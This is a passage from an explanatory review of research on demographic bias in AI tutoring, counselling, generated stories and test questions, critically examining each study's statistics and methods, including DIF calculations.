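*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5-mini, as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry for a simulated student played by a small Llama model. The tutor's prompt stated the student's gender, first language, immigration background or family income, while the student's prompt stayed the same. Another model rated whether the tutor found mistakes, held back the answer, broke the problem into steps, gave the student something to do next and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

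For each pair of labels, the researchers ranked the differences in score by size and calculated

r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋),

where W₊ is the sum of the ranks of differences in favour of one label and W₋ the sum for the other. A value of 0 means that the differences balance out, and 1 or −1 means that they all go the same way. First language and immigration had the largest effects, mainly in physics. For first language, the average size of r there was 0.28 for a DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini.

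These averages leave out the sign of r, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. GPT-5-mini gave tutoring on 150 physics questions, and with 150 pairs of scores the average size of r would be about 0.08 even if labels made no difference. With 15 pairs, the minimum that Zhao and colleagues accepted, it would be about 0.23. Chance alone can therefore easily produce values that reach their threshold for a meaningful effect, 0.10, especially on measures that apply only after the student has made a mistake. The same doubt applies to the average effect of names alone, which was 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other two subjects. The averages also don't show which students got the better tutoring.

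*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes a small test of Khanmigo, an AI assistant made for schools by the nonprofit Khan Academy. One of Khanmigo's tools drafts the legally binding plans that American schools write for students with disabilities. The interventions the tool suggested varied with the student's demographic group, despite Khan Academy's safeguards against bias. The researchers hand-coded only 27 plans per group, so the size of the differences is very uncertain.

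Human feedback shows such patterns too. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers praised minority students too much or held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to...* (Evaristo, 2026) describes a study of nearly 1,000 American elementary and middle school teachers, whose comments on students' ability and effort in mathematics differed slightly by race and gender. None of the AI experiments above had teachers comment on the same work under the same labels, so they can't show whether the models are more biased than teachers are.

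### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B explain mathematics and science problems to Indian and American college students. They invented 100 student profiles for each country. The Indian profiles combined gender, caste, income, disability, type of college, location, school board and language of instruction. The American profiles replaced caste with race and school board with type of school, and left out language of instruction.

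In one task, a model chose among five problems with solutions, from the easiest level to the hardest, for a given student. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers averaged three readability formulas to estimate the school grade needed to follow it. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Sentences that are five words longer raise a text's grade level by about two under this formula. The formula does not measure whether the explanation is correct or how much physics it contains.

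Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave high-income students harder material than low-income students, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81, the largest being for Qwen's choice of problems. The differences were smaller in written explanations. When GPT-4o-mini explained questions from India's engineering entrance exam, its text averaged grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. On the Flesch–Kincaid formula, that gap is equivalent to about one extra word per sentence. For American profiles, the gap was 0.6 grades.

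GPT-4o-mini also wrote more simply for disabled American students, by about 0.8 grades (d = 0.38), while GPT-OSS wrote less simply for disabled Indian students. Profiles from less prestigious colleges generally got simpler text than those from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) or the Ivy League. Most differences by race and caste were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, although GPT-4o wrote more simply for some Hispanic profiles than for White ones.

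The paper is inconsistent about its largest effect. According to the abstract, medium of instruction had the largest single effect in India, but its reported effect sizes range only from 0.14 to 0.26, well below the maximum for income. The paper also reports that IIT students taught in Hindi or a regional language got explanations that were about 2.6 grade levels simpler than those for IIT students taught in English. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with such small overall effects, so it may come from a few profiles.

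Gupta and colleagues also report that explanations for the most privileged and most marginalized profiles were up to 2.55 grades apart. They argue that disadvantages compound, so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate ones. Part of their evidence is that explanations varied more in difficulty as the researchers added traits to the profiles, but that would happen even if the effects only added up. And 100 profiles can't cover the 5,184 possible combinations of traits for Indian students, so a gap between two full combinations is much less certain than an average difference by income.

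The paper's most striking example is a physics problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating supply. Qwen's explanation for a high-income man at an IIT had a reading level of grade 18.7 and began by citing his "prestigious institution" as a sign that he had a solid grasp of physics. The explanation for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area had a reading level of grade 8.4 and included a statement that it would "use simple language and relate the concepts to everyday experiences." It reached the length limit while still covering basic ideas, before getting to the answer.

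The harder explanation made the same physics error as the simpler one. Both subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor. In this kind of circuit the voltages combine like the sides of a right triangle, so the correct figure is about 173 volts. The first explanation still reached the right angle, 60 degrees, because its last step didn't use the mistaken figure. The second student was worse off because the explanation stopped too early, though its shorter words and definition of "phase angle" may have helped. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simpler English may help some learners, and they make no claim about which level of difficulty is best.

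### Advice on college and careers

A less ambitious recommendation is more clearly a disadvantage to a student than a simpler sentence is. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions as an experienced American school counsellor. They wrote 900 short case descriptions, covering situations such as college planning, discipline and selection for gifted programs. They ran 15 versions of each, one with "a student" and 14 with a label for race and gender, social class or immigrant background. With three questions per case, the six models gave 243,000 answers in total. Each answer was a single letter, which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 4.

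Social class made the most difference. In planning for life after graduation, a student described only as low-income scored 0.59 points lower than "a student", and one described only as affluent scored 0.39 points higher. In college counselling, the differences were −0.42 and +0.47. Results by race were mixed. Asian students and Black girls did better than the unlabelled student in college counselling, while Hispanic boys did worse in selection for gifted programs and extracurricular activities.

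Labels mattered much less once the descriptions included facts such as grades and attendance. The average size of the difference fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete ones. For social class, it fell from 0.31 with no information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. The coarse scale may explain some of this drop. If a grade average of 3.8 gets almost every student the top answer, a label can't raise the score further. A label may also shift a model's judgment slightly without changing the letter it picks.

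When descriptions were negative but vague, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", nearly every labelled group scored higher than "a student" with the same description. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that training may have overcorrected for bias. Since the effect appeared in nearly every group, it may have less to do with particular groups than with having a label at all.

The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 had the least bias, with a statistically significant average difference for only one of the 14 labels (working-class). Grok 4.1 Fast treated rich and poor students most differently. DeepSeek's reasoning model still clearly distinguished labelled from unlabelled students even when it had their grades and attendance. These models are newer than those in most of the feedback studies, and GPT-5.2's results show that strong label effects are not inevitable. But the models gave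 only single-letter answers, so it is unclear whether the reasons and discussion of options that a school counsellor would normally want would be less biased too.

### Names and word endings

A name can act as a weak label. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, gave GPT-4o-mini nothing but a student's first and last name and asked it to predict the student's mathematics score. They used 45,000 name combinations, none of them chosen to represent Black students. The average predictions for boys were:

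| Origin of the name | Predicted school mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 |
| Indian | 85.6 |
| White American | 84.7 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 |
| Thai | 79.2 |

The model gave girls scores 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than boys in every group. But when the researchers asked what to pay the student as a research assistant, it suggested up to 50 cents an hour less for girls. Western first names raised the predicted scores of some students. In a later comparison, the model predicted 82.5 for girls with Thai first and last names, and 84.3 for girls with a Western first name and a Thai last name.

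The gap between Chinese and Thai names suggests that studies that group all Asian students together can miss large differences. But the experiment measures stereotypes in the model's guesses, not bias in marking. The model had to guess a number from only a name, whereas a teacher asking for a mark would also supply the student's work, and the name would probably matter less. The guesses were also unrealistically high. For a national competition scored out of 150, the model predicted averages between 113 and 136, far above what most entrants get.

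In some languages, students reveal their gender through ordinary grammar. An Italian who is undecided about what to study writes "indeciso" if he is male and "indecisa" if she is female. Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Names*, asked 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend five Italian degree courses, changing only these gendered endings in the request. In one pair of replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both students. Its other suggestions were medicine, communication and biotechnology for the male student, and nursing, language mediation and psychology for the female student.

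To measure the shift, the researchers gave five points for a science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) degree in first place, four for one in second place and so on, for a maximum of 15. They compared the score distributions using the earth mover's distance, which here is the average number of points scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between masculine and feminine prompts was 1.20 points, and feminine prompts led to lower scores. With typical male and female names added, it rose to 1.73. By this and two other measures, the gap with word endings alone was 61 to 76% as large as the gap with names added.

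These averages overstate what an Italian student would see when asking for advice. When the prompt said "I am a student", the distance was 0.50 points, about the same as removing a STEM degree from last place in half of the lists. It was 0.57 when a parent asked about a son or daughter, and 2.62 when the prompt told the model "You are a student." The last kind of prompt is useful for simulating students, but few people would use it to get advice about their own studies.

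When prompts did not indicate gender, the recommendations were closer to those for masculine prompts (a distance of 0.36) than to those for feminine prompts (0.86). Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the differences in STEM scores by about a quarter but had little effect on the wider mix of subjects. Newer models were not always less biased; Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

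### When a label is useful

The main defence of this adaptation is that good teachers do it too. A student who is learning English may need an explanation of a rule that a native speaker already follows, and one who has given up may need encouragement before criticism. Supporters of culturally responsive teaching also argue that students engage more when a teacher acknowledges their background. Tan and colleagues write that adapting to students may be better than ignoring who they are, but they object that developers rarely disclose how their products adapt and that the models seem to rely on stereotypes. Tanya Baker, director of the nonprofit National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report she was worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

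The prompts also invited adaptation. Tan and colleagues asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, then added one fact about the student. A person given the same instructions might reasonably assume that the fact was included for a reason. This helps explain why the models responded to the labels, but it doesn't mean every response was good.

A label is useful if it helps predict something the model needs to know and cannot learn from the student's work. Suppose that 60% of English learners and 20% of other students need help with verb tenses. Before reading an essay, a teacher would learn a lot from the label. Now suppose the essay contains no tense errors, which happens with 5% of essays by students who need the help and 80% of essays by those who don't. For an English learner, the chance of needing help falls to

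(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 9%,

and for another student it falls to about 2%. The label made a difference of 40 percentage points before the teacher read the essay but only about 7 afterwards. These numbers are invented, but the label effects in the counselling study shrank in a similar way once the models had grades and attendance.

Most labels describing a student should have very little effect on comments about an essay. Every student who writes the pronoun "I" in lower case should get the same correction. A learning need can still justify changing the wording or length of the feedback, because an essay may not show how well its writer reads feedback. A student's own request is a better guide than a category, since two English learners may want different kinds of help.

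Low-income students are less likely to finish university, so knowing a student's income may improve a forecast. But that isn't a reason for a counsellor to recommend a less ambitious path to a student with good grades. A better response would be to mention grants and living costs. Italian women may choose engineering less often than Italian men do, but a model that steers them away from it for that reason helps to preserve the pattern. Withholding demographic labels from the model would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also remove the information the model needs to mention grants.

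None of these studies measured effects on learning. They used stored essays, invented profiles or simulated students, so no student read the feedback, revised a draft or chose a degree because of it. The effects could differ between students, since simpler explanations might help a student who would otherwise give up but hold back one who was ready for more.

Research on teachers suggests that low expectations can harm students. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo describe a 2005 study by David Figlio, who compared siblings and found that teachers expected less of children whose names suggested lower status, and that this affected the children's results. For example, a boy named Damarcus would score 1.1 percentile points lower in mathematics and reading than his brother Dwayne. They also cite a 2004 study in which the link between names and later outcomes disappeared after the researchers accounted for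 family background. Both studies are about people, and a chatbot's responses may affect a student more or less than the expectations of a teacher who sees her every day.

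## Stories and practice problems written for students

A teacher who asks a chatbot for ten fraction problems rarely says who should be in them, so the model chooses the characters. If a problem begins with "Emma has 12 apples", the name makes "she" more likely in the text that follows and can also affect details such as the character's hobby. In a story with two characters, the model's choice of the second name also depends on which character needs help. A model that almost never gives a certain name to the only character in a story may therefore use it often in one particular role. The model makes these choices even when the prompt doesn't mention students' race or sex.

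### Star students and struggling students

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five models (ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) between August and November 2023. Most of the prompts were about work or relationships, but 30 were about school, two for each of 15 subjects. For science, one prompt asked for a story about an American student who excels in the class, and the other asked for one about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times, producing a total of 75,000 classroom stories about one student and 75,000 about a pair.

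The role made an enormous difference to some names:

| Name | Only student | Star | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | never a star |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

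The last column is what Shieh and colleagues call the subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = share of the weaker roles / share of the stronger roles.

Maria was the struggling student in 18.1% of the stories about a pair and the star in 0.49%, a ratio of about 37. A ratio of 1 would mean that the name appeared equally often in both roles. The researchers calculate the same ratio for whole groups, such as Hispanic boys.

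For stories about one student, the representation ratio is a group's share of the characters divided by its share of the US population. An estimated 71.0% of the characters in ChatGPT 3.5's stories were White, compared with 59.3% of Americans, a ratio of 1.20. The median ratio for White characters across the five models was 1.25. Across all the topics, the medians for minority groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66.

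Some of the study's most striking ratios are unstable because their denominators are very small. Shieh and colleagues report in a 2025 summary that Claude 2.0 made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once, so one more star named Juan would have halved the ratio. For the other four models together, the counts are 833 and 11, a ratio of 76. It is safer to say that Juan was the struggling student in about 9% of Claude's stories about a pair and almost never the star, which is still very lopsided.

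The prompt may have caused some of the imbalance. It describes the star as American but doesn't specify where the struggling student comes from, so a model could reasonably make the second student a foreigner, as several of the published stories do. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed is a "cantankerous" engineering student from Cairo who struggles with English. In a Claude story, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish: "Although Spanish was her native language, she had trouble reading and writing it." The prompt's wording can help explain why Maria is from Mexico, but hardly why she needs John's help with Spanish. Describing the struggling student as American instead would show how much the wording matters.

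*Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a later version of the study by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, reports that female characters were more often the star of these stories in every subject, including mathematics. White girls had a median ratio of 0.25. In stories about work, however, women were more often in the weaker role.

### Guessing race from a first name

Most of the stories gave only a first name, so the researchers had to estimate race from the name, using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. Because 72.3% of the Marias in those records are Hispanic, each Maria in a story counts as 0.723 of a Hispanic character, and other groups share the remaining 0.277. The Florida records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers relied on the names on Wikipedia of people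 from the relevant countries.

This method has several sources of error. Florida's voters are 63.9% White, a higher share than in the country as a whole. A program that drew names at random from the voter list would therefore get a representation ratio of 1.08 for White characters, about a third of the way from 1 to the median of 1.25. Florida also has many older residents and many families from Cuba, so its names are not typical of the country. In the data, 86.8% of people named James are White. If a model writes a story about a Black student named James, the method counts him as mostly White, which makes Black characters seem rarer than they are.

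When each name is divided fractionally among groups, common names can also outweigh the names that most clearly signal a group. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of Sarahs were Asian. The 10,925 star students called Sarah would then add about 219 Asian characters to the count, while all 52 star students called Priya would add about 35. This may be why the results for Asian women conflict. When every name was counted, Asian women were more often stars, with a median ratio of 0.45. When the researchers focused on more distinctively Asian names, ChatGPT 4's ratio was 173, in the other direction.

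These problems mainly affect the estimates of how often each group appears. The contrast between Maria's two roles doesn't depend on them, because the name is the same in both.

### More women, described differently

The newer studies of generated stories mostly deal with gender, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still make Maria the struggling student. In many generated texts about working adults, women now outnumber men. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. They inferred gender from the character's name. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Post-training is a likely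 cause of the shift toward women, since the much older GPT-2 XL made 82% of its characters men, but that model differs from the newer ones in many other ways.

The order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. Chen and colleagues ranked them by the share of men in the stories, then compared this ranking with US employment statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of occupations:

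τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

For Gemma 2 27B, τ was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the statistics, so about 86% and 81% of the pairs of jobs were in the same order. All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the statistics, but sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o agreed with the ratings on about 78% of pairs and with the statistics on about 77%. These results support the claim that the models kept a familiar ranking of jobs more strongly than the claim that they follow stereotypes instead of reality.

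In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations. On average, the models wrote about more women than men, even in jobs that mostly men do, but they described them differently. When the prompt didn't specify gender, the words that distinguished GPT-4o-mini's female engineers included "empowered" and "young", while those that distinguished its male engineers included "startup" and "technical".

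To see whether such differences were systematic, the team also asked for women and men explicitly and collected the typical words from those texts. For each word in a list S, they found the closest word in the explicit list for women (F) and in the one for men (M), using embeddings, and averaged the distances. The score is

average distance from S to F − average distance from S to M,

so a negative score means that the words resemble those for explicitly requested women. The lists from the open prompts leaned in the expected directions, and more strongly in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5. Having more women in the texts had not made the descriptions more alike.

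However, the score doesn't measure harm. The typical words for explicitly female engineers also included "awards" and "Stanford", which are not demeaning. People have to judge which differences are stereotypes, and Mickel and colleagues did this separately by comparing clusters of words with social science research. Their method builds on *Marked Personas* (2023), which found more racial stereotypes in descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in human-written descriptions from the same prompts.

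A small test suggests that the pattern may extend to other countries and newer chatbots. Daily Maverick (2026), a South African news outlet, had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot continue stories about characters who each had one of 12 South African names. In one story, the character has just collected a school-leaving certificate and can't wait to tell the family. The outlet reported in its headline that AI gives men futures and women feelings. The test used only 112 prompts, about nine per name, which is too few to establish a pattern but is a reason to do a proper study.

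### Children's stories and talking animals

Stories that AI models write for children often contain more male than female names and words. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for simple stories that a child could understand. They counted male and female names and gendered words, such as "madame", and subtracted the female share from the male share. With no further instructions, GPT-4o had a gap of 0.43, meaning about 72% of the gendered words were male. Three of the other models had similar gaps, while the smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was close to even.

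The researchers then asked for stories involving particular traits. Traits that psychologists link to female stereotypes, such as empathy, lowered GPT-4o's male share to about 61%, still a majority, and traits linked to male stereotypes raised it to about 76%. However, the count covers every character, so a story about a girl with a father and two brothers could count as mostly male.

Animals leave the model even more freedom, since nothing in the plot requires a bear to be a he or a she. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. They collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences and compared them with 1,327 by people:

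| Writer | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

When the models gave an animal a gender, it was male 95% of the time, compared with 75% for people. Out of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. Changing the models' temperature setting made little difference.

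Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. That slightly overstates the gap, because the people wrote only about the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, which makes the difference a little under fivefold. The people were volunteers who found the survey through The Pudding, a data journalism outlet, so they may not write like typical parents or teachers.

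Human authors have long favored male animals too. In an earlier survey of 300 popular children's books, described by the University of Washington (2026), more than 90% of the frogs and wolves were male. The combination of many neutral animals with almost no female ones seems new. Melanie Walsh, who worked on both studies, suspects that developers use neutrality to avoid gender bias, but this is a guess, since most of the models are proprietary. A neutral bear does no obvious harm by itself, and a girl can imagine it as she likes. But if the models had kept the same number of neutral animals and divided the rest evenly between male and female, about 21% would have been female instead of 2%.

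GPT-4o's gender bias varied with the kind of text. It made most workers women in stories about jobs, but used mostly male words in children's stories and made almost no animals female. Developers may have corrected the job-story bias that researchers had studied most, without affecting much else. The studies measured gender differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Word problems, lessons and history

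Research on AI-generated mathematics problems has warned of bias more than it has measured it. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of AI-personalized tasks in middle school, notes that models learn from existing problems, and that analyses of textbooks have found cultural bias in the characters' names, gender roles and activities. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *Investigating Bias*, cite earlier work in which models favoured Western names, foods and places even when writing in Arabic. Problems can also be unsuitable for students without containing a stereotype, as in one ChatGPT wrote for middle schoolers in which someone loses five pounds a month on a weight-loss program.

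Adapting problems to a student's culture, with familiar foods and currencies, could help the student focus on the mathematics. But Suchdev warns in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, a study of translated word problems in seven languages, that a model's changes may be superficial, stereotyped or wrong. Replacing a sandwich with a samosa doesn't affect the problem, but replacing a price of 3 dollars with 3 rupees makes the answer look absurd, and a student who checks it may think she has made a mistake.

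Longer lesson texts have room for whole characters. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, examined AI-generated lessons for training tutors. One of them profiles successful students from different countries:

| Student | Some of the traits in the lesson |
|---|---|
| Sarah Thompson, American | independence, creativity, leadership |
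| Li Wei, Chinese | precision, discipline, academic achievement |
| Aisha Mohammed, Nigerian | resilience, resourcefulness, empowerment |
| Michael Jensen, German | practicality, technical expertise, vocational training |

New tutors who read these profiles together could learn to expect discipline from Chinese students and creativity from American ones, even though every trait is positive and each profile would be fine by itself.

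Peng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a program could find such words as well as people can. They calculated bias scores from the program's words and from the people's words. Each score measures whether one group's words are closer in meaning to certain traits than another group's are. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993, but with only four texts, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.7. The scores were small, between −0.17 and 0.24. For lessons with several groups, the program averages the scores for each pair of groups, so opposite biases can cancel out.

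Good evidence on history materials is even harder to find, and the closest comes from the AI-generated stories studied by Shieh and colleagues. They searched for the term "Native American", because first names rarely identify Native American characters, and found that in 68 of 109 results it was only a historical topic for a class to study. In 18 of the 19 stories that put a Native American in the stronger role, that person was teaching a traditional hobby, such as making dreamcatchers. A student who read only these stories would see little sign that Native Americans also study subjects such as science. Exam passages normally go through a fairness review, but a worksheet generated the night before a lesson may get only a quick look.

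### Could the stories lower test scores?

Shieh and colleagues argue that stories like Maria's can harm students through stereotype threat, the fear of being judged by a negative stereotype about one's group. In theory, this fear takes up attention during a test and lowers the score. In the 2024 version of their study, they describe the effect as well established and say that names and pronouns can trigger it without the reader noticing. In the later version, they are more cautious and acknowledge that they did not examine how the texts affect people.

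The research on stereotype threat is in dispute. In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (2018), Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested 2,064 Dutch high school students. The study was a registered report, which means the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick the most flattering analysis afterward. They found no effect on girls' scores, even when they took into account how much the girls identified with mathematics or with being female, how anxious mathematics made them, or how hard the test was.

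*A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* is closer to the claim about reading, because it tested reminders of identity. It repeated a 1999 experiment by Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady, and found that reminding Asian women of identities linked to stereotypes about mathematics did not change their scores on a later test. Shieh and colleagues rely partly on later work by two of the researchers who ran the 1999 experiment. Earlier positive results may also overstate the support for the theory, because effects appeared more often in published studies than in unpublished ones, according to FORRT's textbook chapter *Stereotype Threat*.

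In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, the psychologist Mary Murphy defends the theory, arguing that the effect depends on the setting and on which stereotypes are strong at the time. Murphy cites a forthcoming analysis of many studies in which the effect on women's mathematics scores had declined, perhaps because the stereotype had weakened, while the effect of stereotypes about Black people's intelligence had not. An appeal to context can explain away almost any failed replication, but researchers can test whether the effect differs between race and gender.

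The worst classroom stories concerned race and ethnicity, while girls were usually the stars, so null results for girls in mathematics don't rule out harm to a Hispanic or Black student. But even if race had a real effect in the laboratory, that would not show that reading about a struggling Maria in a 100-word story is enough to trigger it. Researchers could test this by randomly giving students practice materials with different people in the weaker roles and comparing their later test scores.

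Students could also suffer in ways that test scores don't measure. Shieh and colleagues describe an experiment in which women studying mathematics, science or engineering watched a video of professionals in their field. When men heavily outnumbered women in the video, the students reported a weaker sense of belonging and less motivation. A name in a practice problem is a much weaker signal than such a video, but a student may read hundreds of problems in a year.

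## Test questions written by language models

An unfamiliar setting in an exam question can lower a student's score. Large testing programs therefore try out new questions on students before counting them, and check whether any group finds a question harder than equally able students in other groups do. The few studies that ran these checks on generated questions found about as many group differences as in human-written ones. But those studies covered few groups, and quizzes that teachers generate for their own classes don't go through these checks.

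### From prompt to scored question

Automatic question generation is older than chatbots. Early programs put different numbers into a template such as "a + b = ?". A language model can write a whole question, including the wrong options, from a description of what to test.

In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions in Polish for fourth-graders (aged about 10). The IEA, which runs the international TIMSS tests in mathematics and science, funded the work. The first prompt gave the subject, the topic and its definition, the kind of thinking required, the age group, the format and up to five real TIMSS questions as examples. It contained nothing about pupils' backgrounds or settings to avoid.

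Some systems also use a model to criticize the drafts. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, had OpenAI's o3-mini write multiple-choice questions from college syllabuses and old homework. The model then judged each question good or bad, and the program added some of both kinds to the prompt for the next question. Once there were 20 good questions, a final round removed those with a disputed answer or a poor fit to the course and kept the ten hardest. This can catch a wrong answer key, but a model that reviews its own questions may miss the same problems it missed when writing them.

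In a guide for state agencies from the Center for Assessment, Lorié and Dadey (2026) argue that human experts should keep the main responsibility for defining the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure. Human reviewers then check the questions for fairness. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, list the guidelines for Smarter Balanced, an American maker of state tests. Questions should not test irrelevant knowledge that helps or hurts some groups, should not upset or distract students, and should portray people respectfully. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (2024) proposes software that filters generated texts before the reviewers see them, which would save time. Its definition of a fairness problem comes from one testing program and may not suit another.

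The surviving questions go into a field trial. Smarter Balanced places up to ten unscored questions among the 20 to 35 scored ones on a real test, so students have a reason to try hard on all of them. Statisticians then check how many students got each new question right, whether stronger students did better on it than weaker ones (its discrimination), and whether it has differential item functioning (DIF).

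### Difficulty that comes from the setting

Suppose a test of percentages asks what a family pays for a $40 meal with a 15% tip. A student from a country without tipping may not know that the tip is added to the bill, and answer $6. She loses the mark even though she calculated 15% of 40 correctly. Idioms can cause a similar problem. If a science question says that an experiment "went south", a student who is learning English may look for a compass direction. The same expression would be fair in a test of English idioms, because understanding it is part of what that test measures.

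Background knowledge can also give some students an unearned advantage. A baseball fan may be able to answer questions about a passage on baseball without reading it closely, while a classmate has to work out what an inning is.

A model that gets no instructions about a question's setting will probably choose one that is common in its training text, which may be unfamiliar to some students. The characters' names and roles can also be skewed, as in generated stories, but a name rarely makes the arithmetic harder.

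*Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* analyzed the answers of 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg to 612 picture-based mathematics questions, generated from 48 templates with different settings and mental demands. The mental demands explained most of the differences in difficulty, but the setting had more influence in the early grades. The questions contained little text, so the results may not apply to long word problems.

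### Calculating DIF

Isley and colleagues used a standard formula for the probability that a student answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the student's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. If a question has no DIF, the same a and b work for everyone. If b is higher for one group, its members have a lower chance of success than equally able students in the other group.

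The Mantel–Haenszel method looks for such differences without fitting this curve. It sorts students into levels by their test scores and compares two groups within each level. The reference group is usually the majority, and the focal group is the one that may be at a disadvantage. At one level, the results might be:

| Group | Right | Wrong | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | 20 | 4.00 |
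| Focal | 70 | 30 | 2.33 |

The odds ratio is (80 × 30) / (70 × 20) = 1.71. With several levels, the method combines them as

α = Σ (R₁F₀ / N) / Σ (F₁R₀ / N),

where R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the reference group at each level, F₁ and F₀ are the same for the focal group, and N is the number of students at that level. ETS converts the result into an index:

−2.35 × ln(1.71) ≈ −1.27.

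A negative value means that the question is harder for the focal group. ETS treats an index below 1 in absolute value as negligible, one from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and one above 1.5 as large. A moderate difference must also be statistically significant, and a large one must be significantly greater than 1. The index of −1.27 is moderate in size, but with only 200 students it is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is not statistically significant. If ten levels all had these counts, with 1,000 students in each group, the index would be about five times its standard error.

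If a is the same for both groups, the log of the odds ratio, ln α, equals a times the difference in b. With a = 1.3, the average for Isley and colleagues' generated questions, b would be about 0.41 higher for the focal group. A focal-group student would have to be 0.41 standard deviations more able than a reference-group student to have the same chance of a right answer.

Comparing students within levels matters because a large overall gap can exist without any DIF. Suppose 80% of strong students and 40% of weak students answer correctly, whichever group they belong to. If three-quarters of the reference group are strong but only a quarter of the focal group are, 70% of the reference group and 50% of the focal group will answer correctly, even though the odds ratio at each level is 1.

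The method can miss bias that affects every question equally, because the levels usually come from scores on the same test. If every question were equally biased against the focal group, its members would get lower scores, and the method would compare them with weaker students from the reference group. Each question would then look fair. This is a particular concern when one model writes the entire test, since the same assumptions may run through all the questions.

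### When DIF reflects the subject

Differential item functioning (DIF) doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Maeda and Lu looked for the causes of DIF in 42,180 English and mathematics questions that Smarter Balanced, where Maeda works, had tried out on students in grades 3 to 11. They trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its text, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction.

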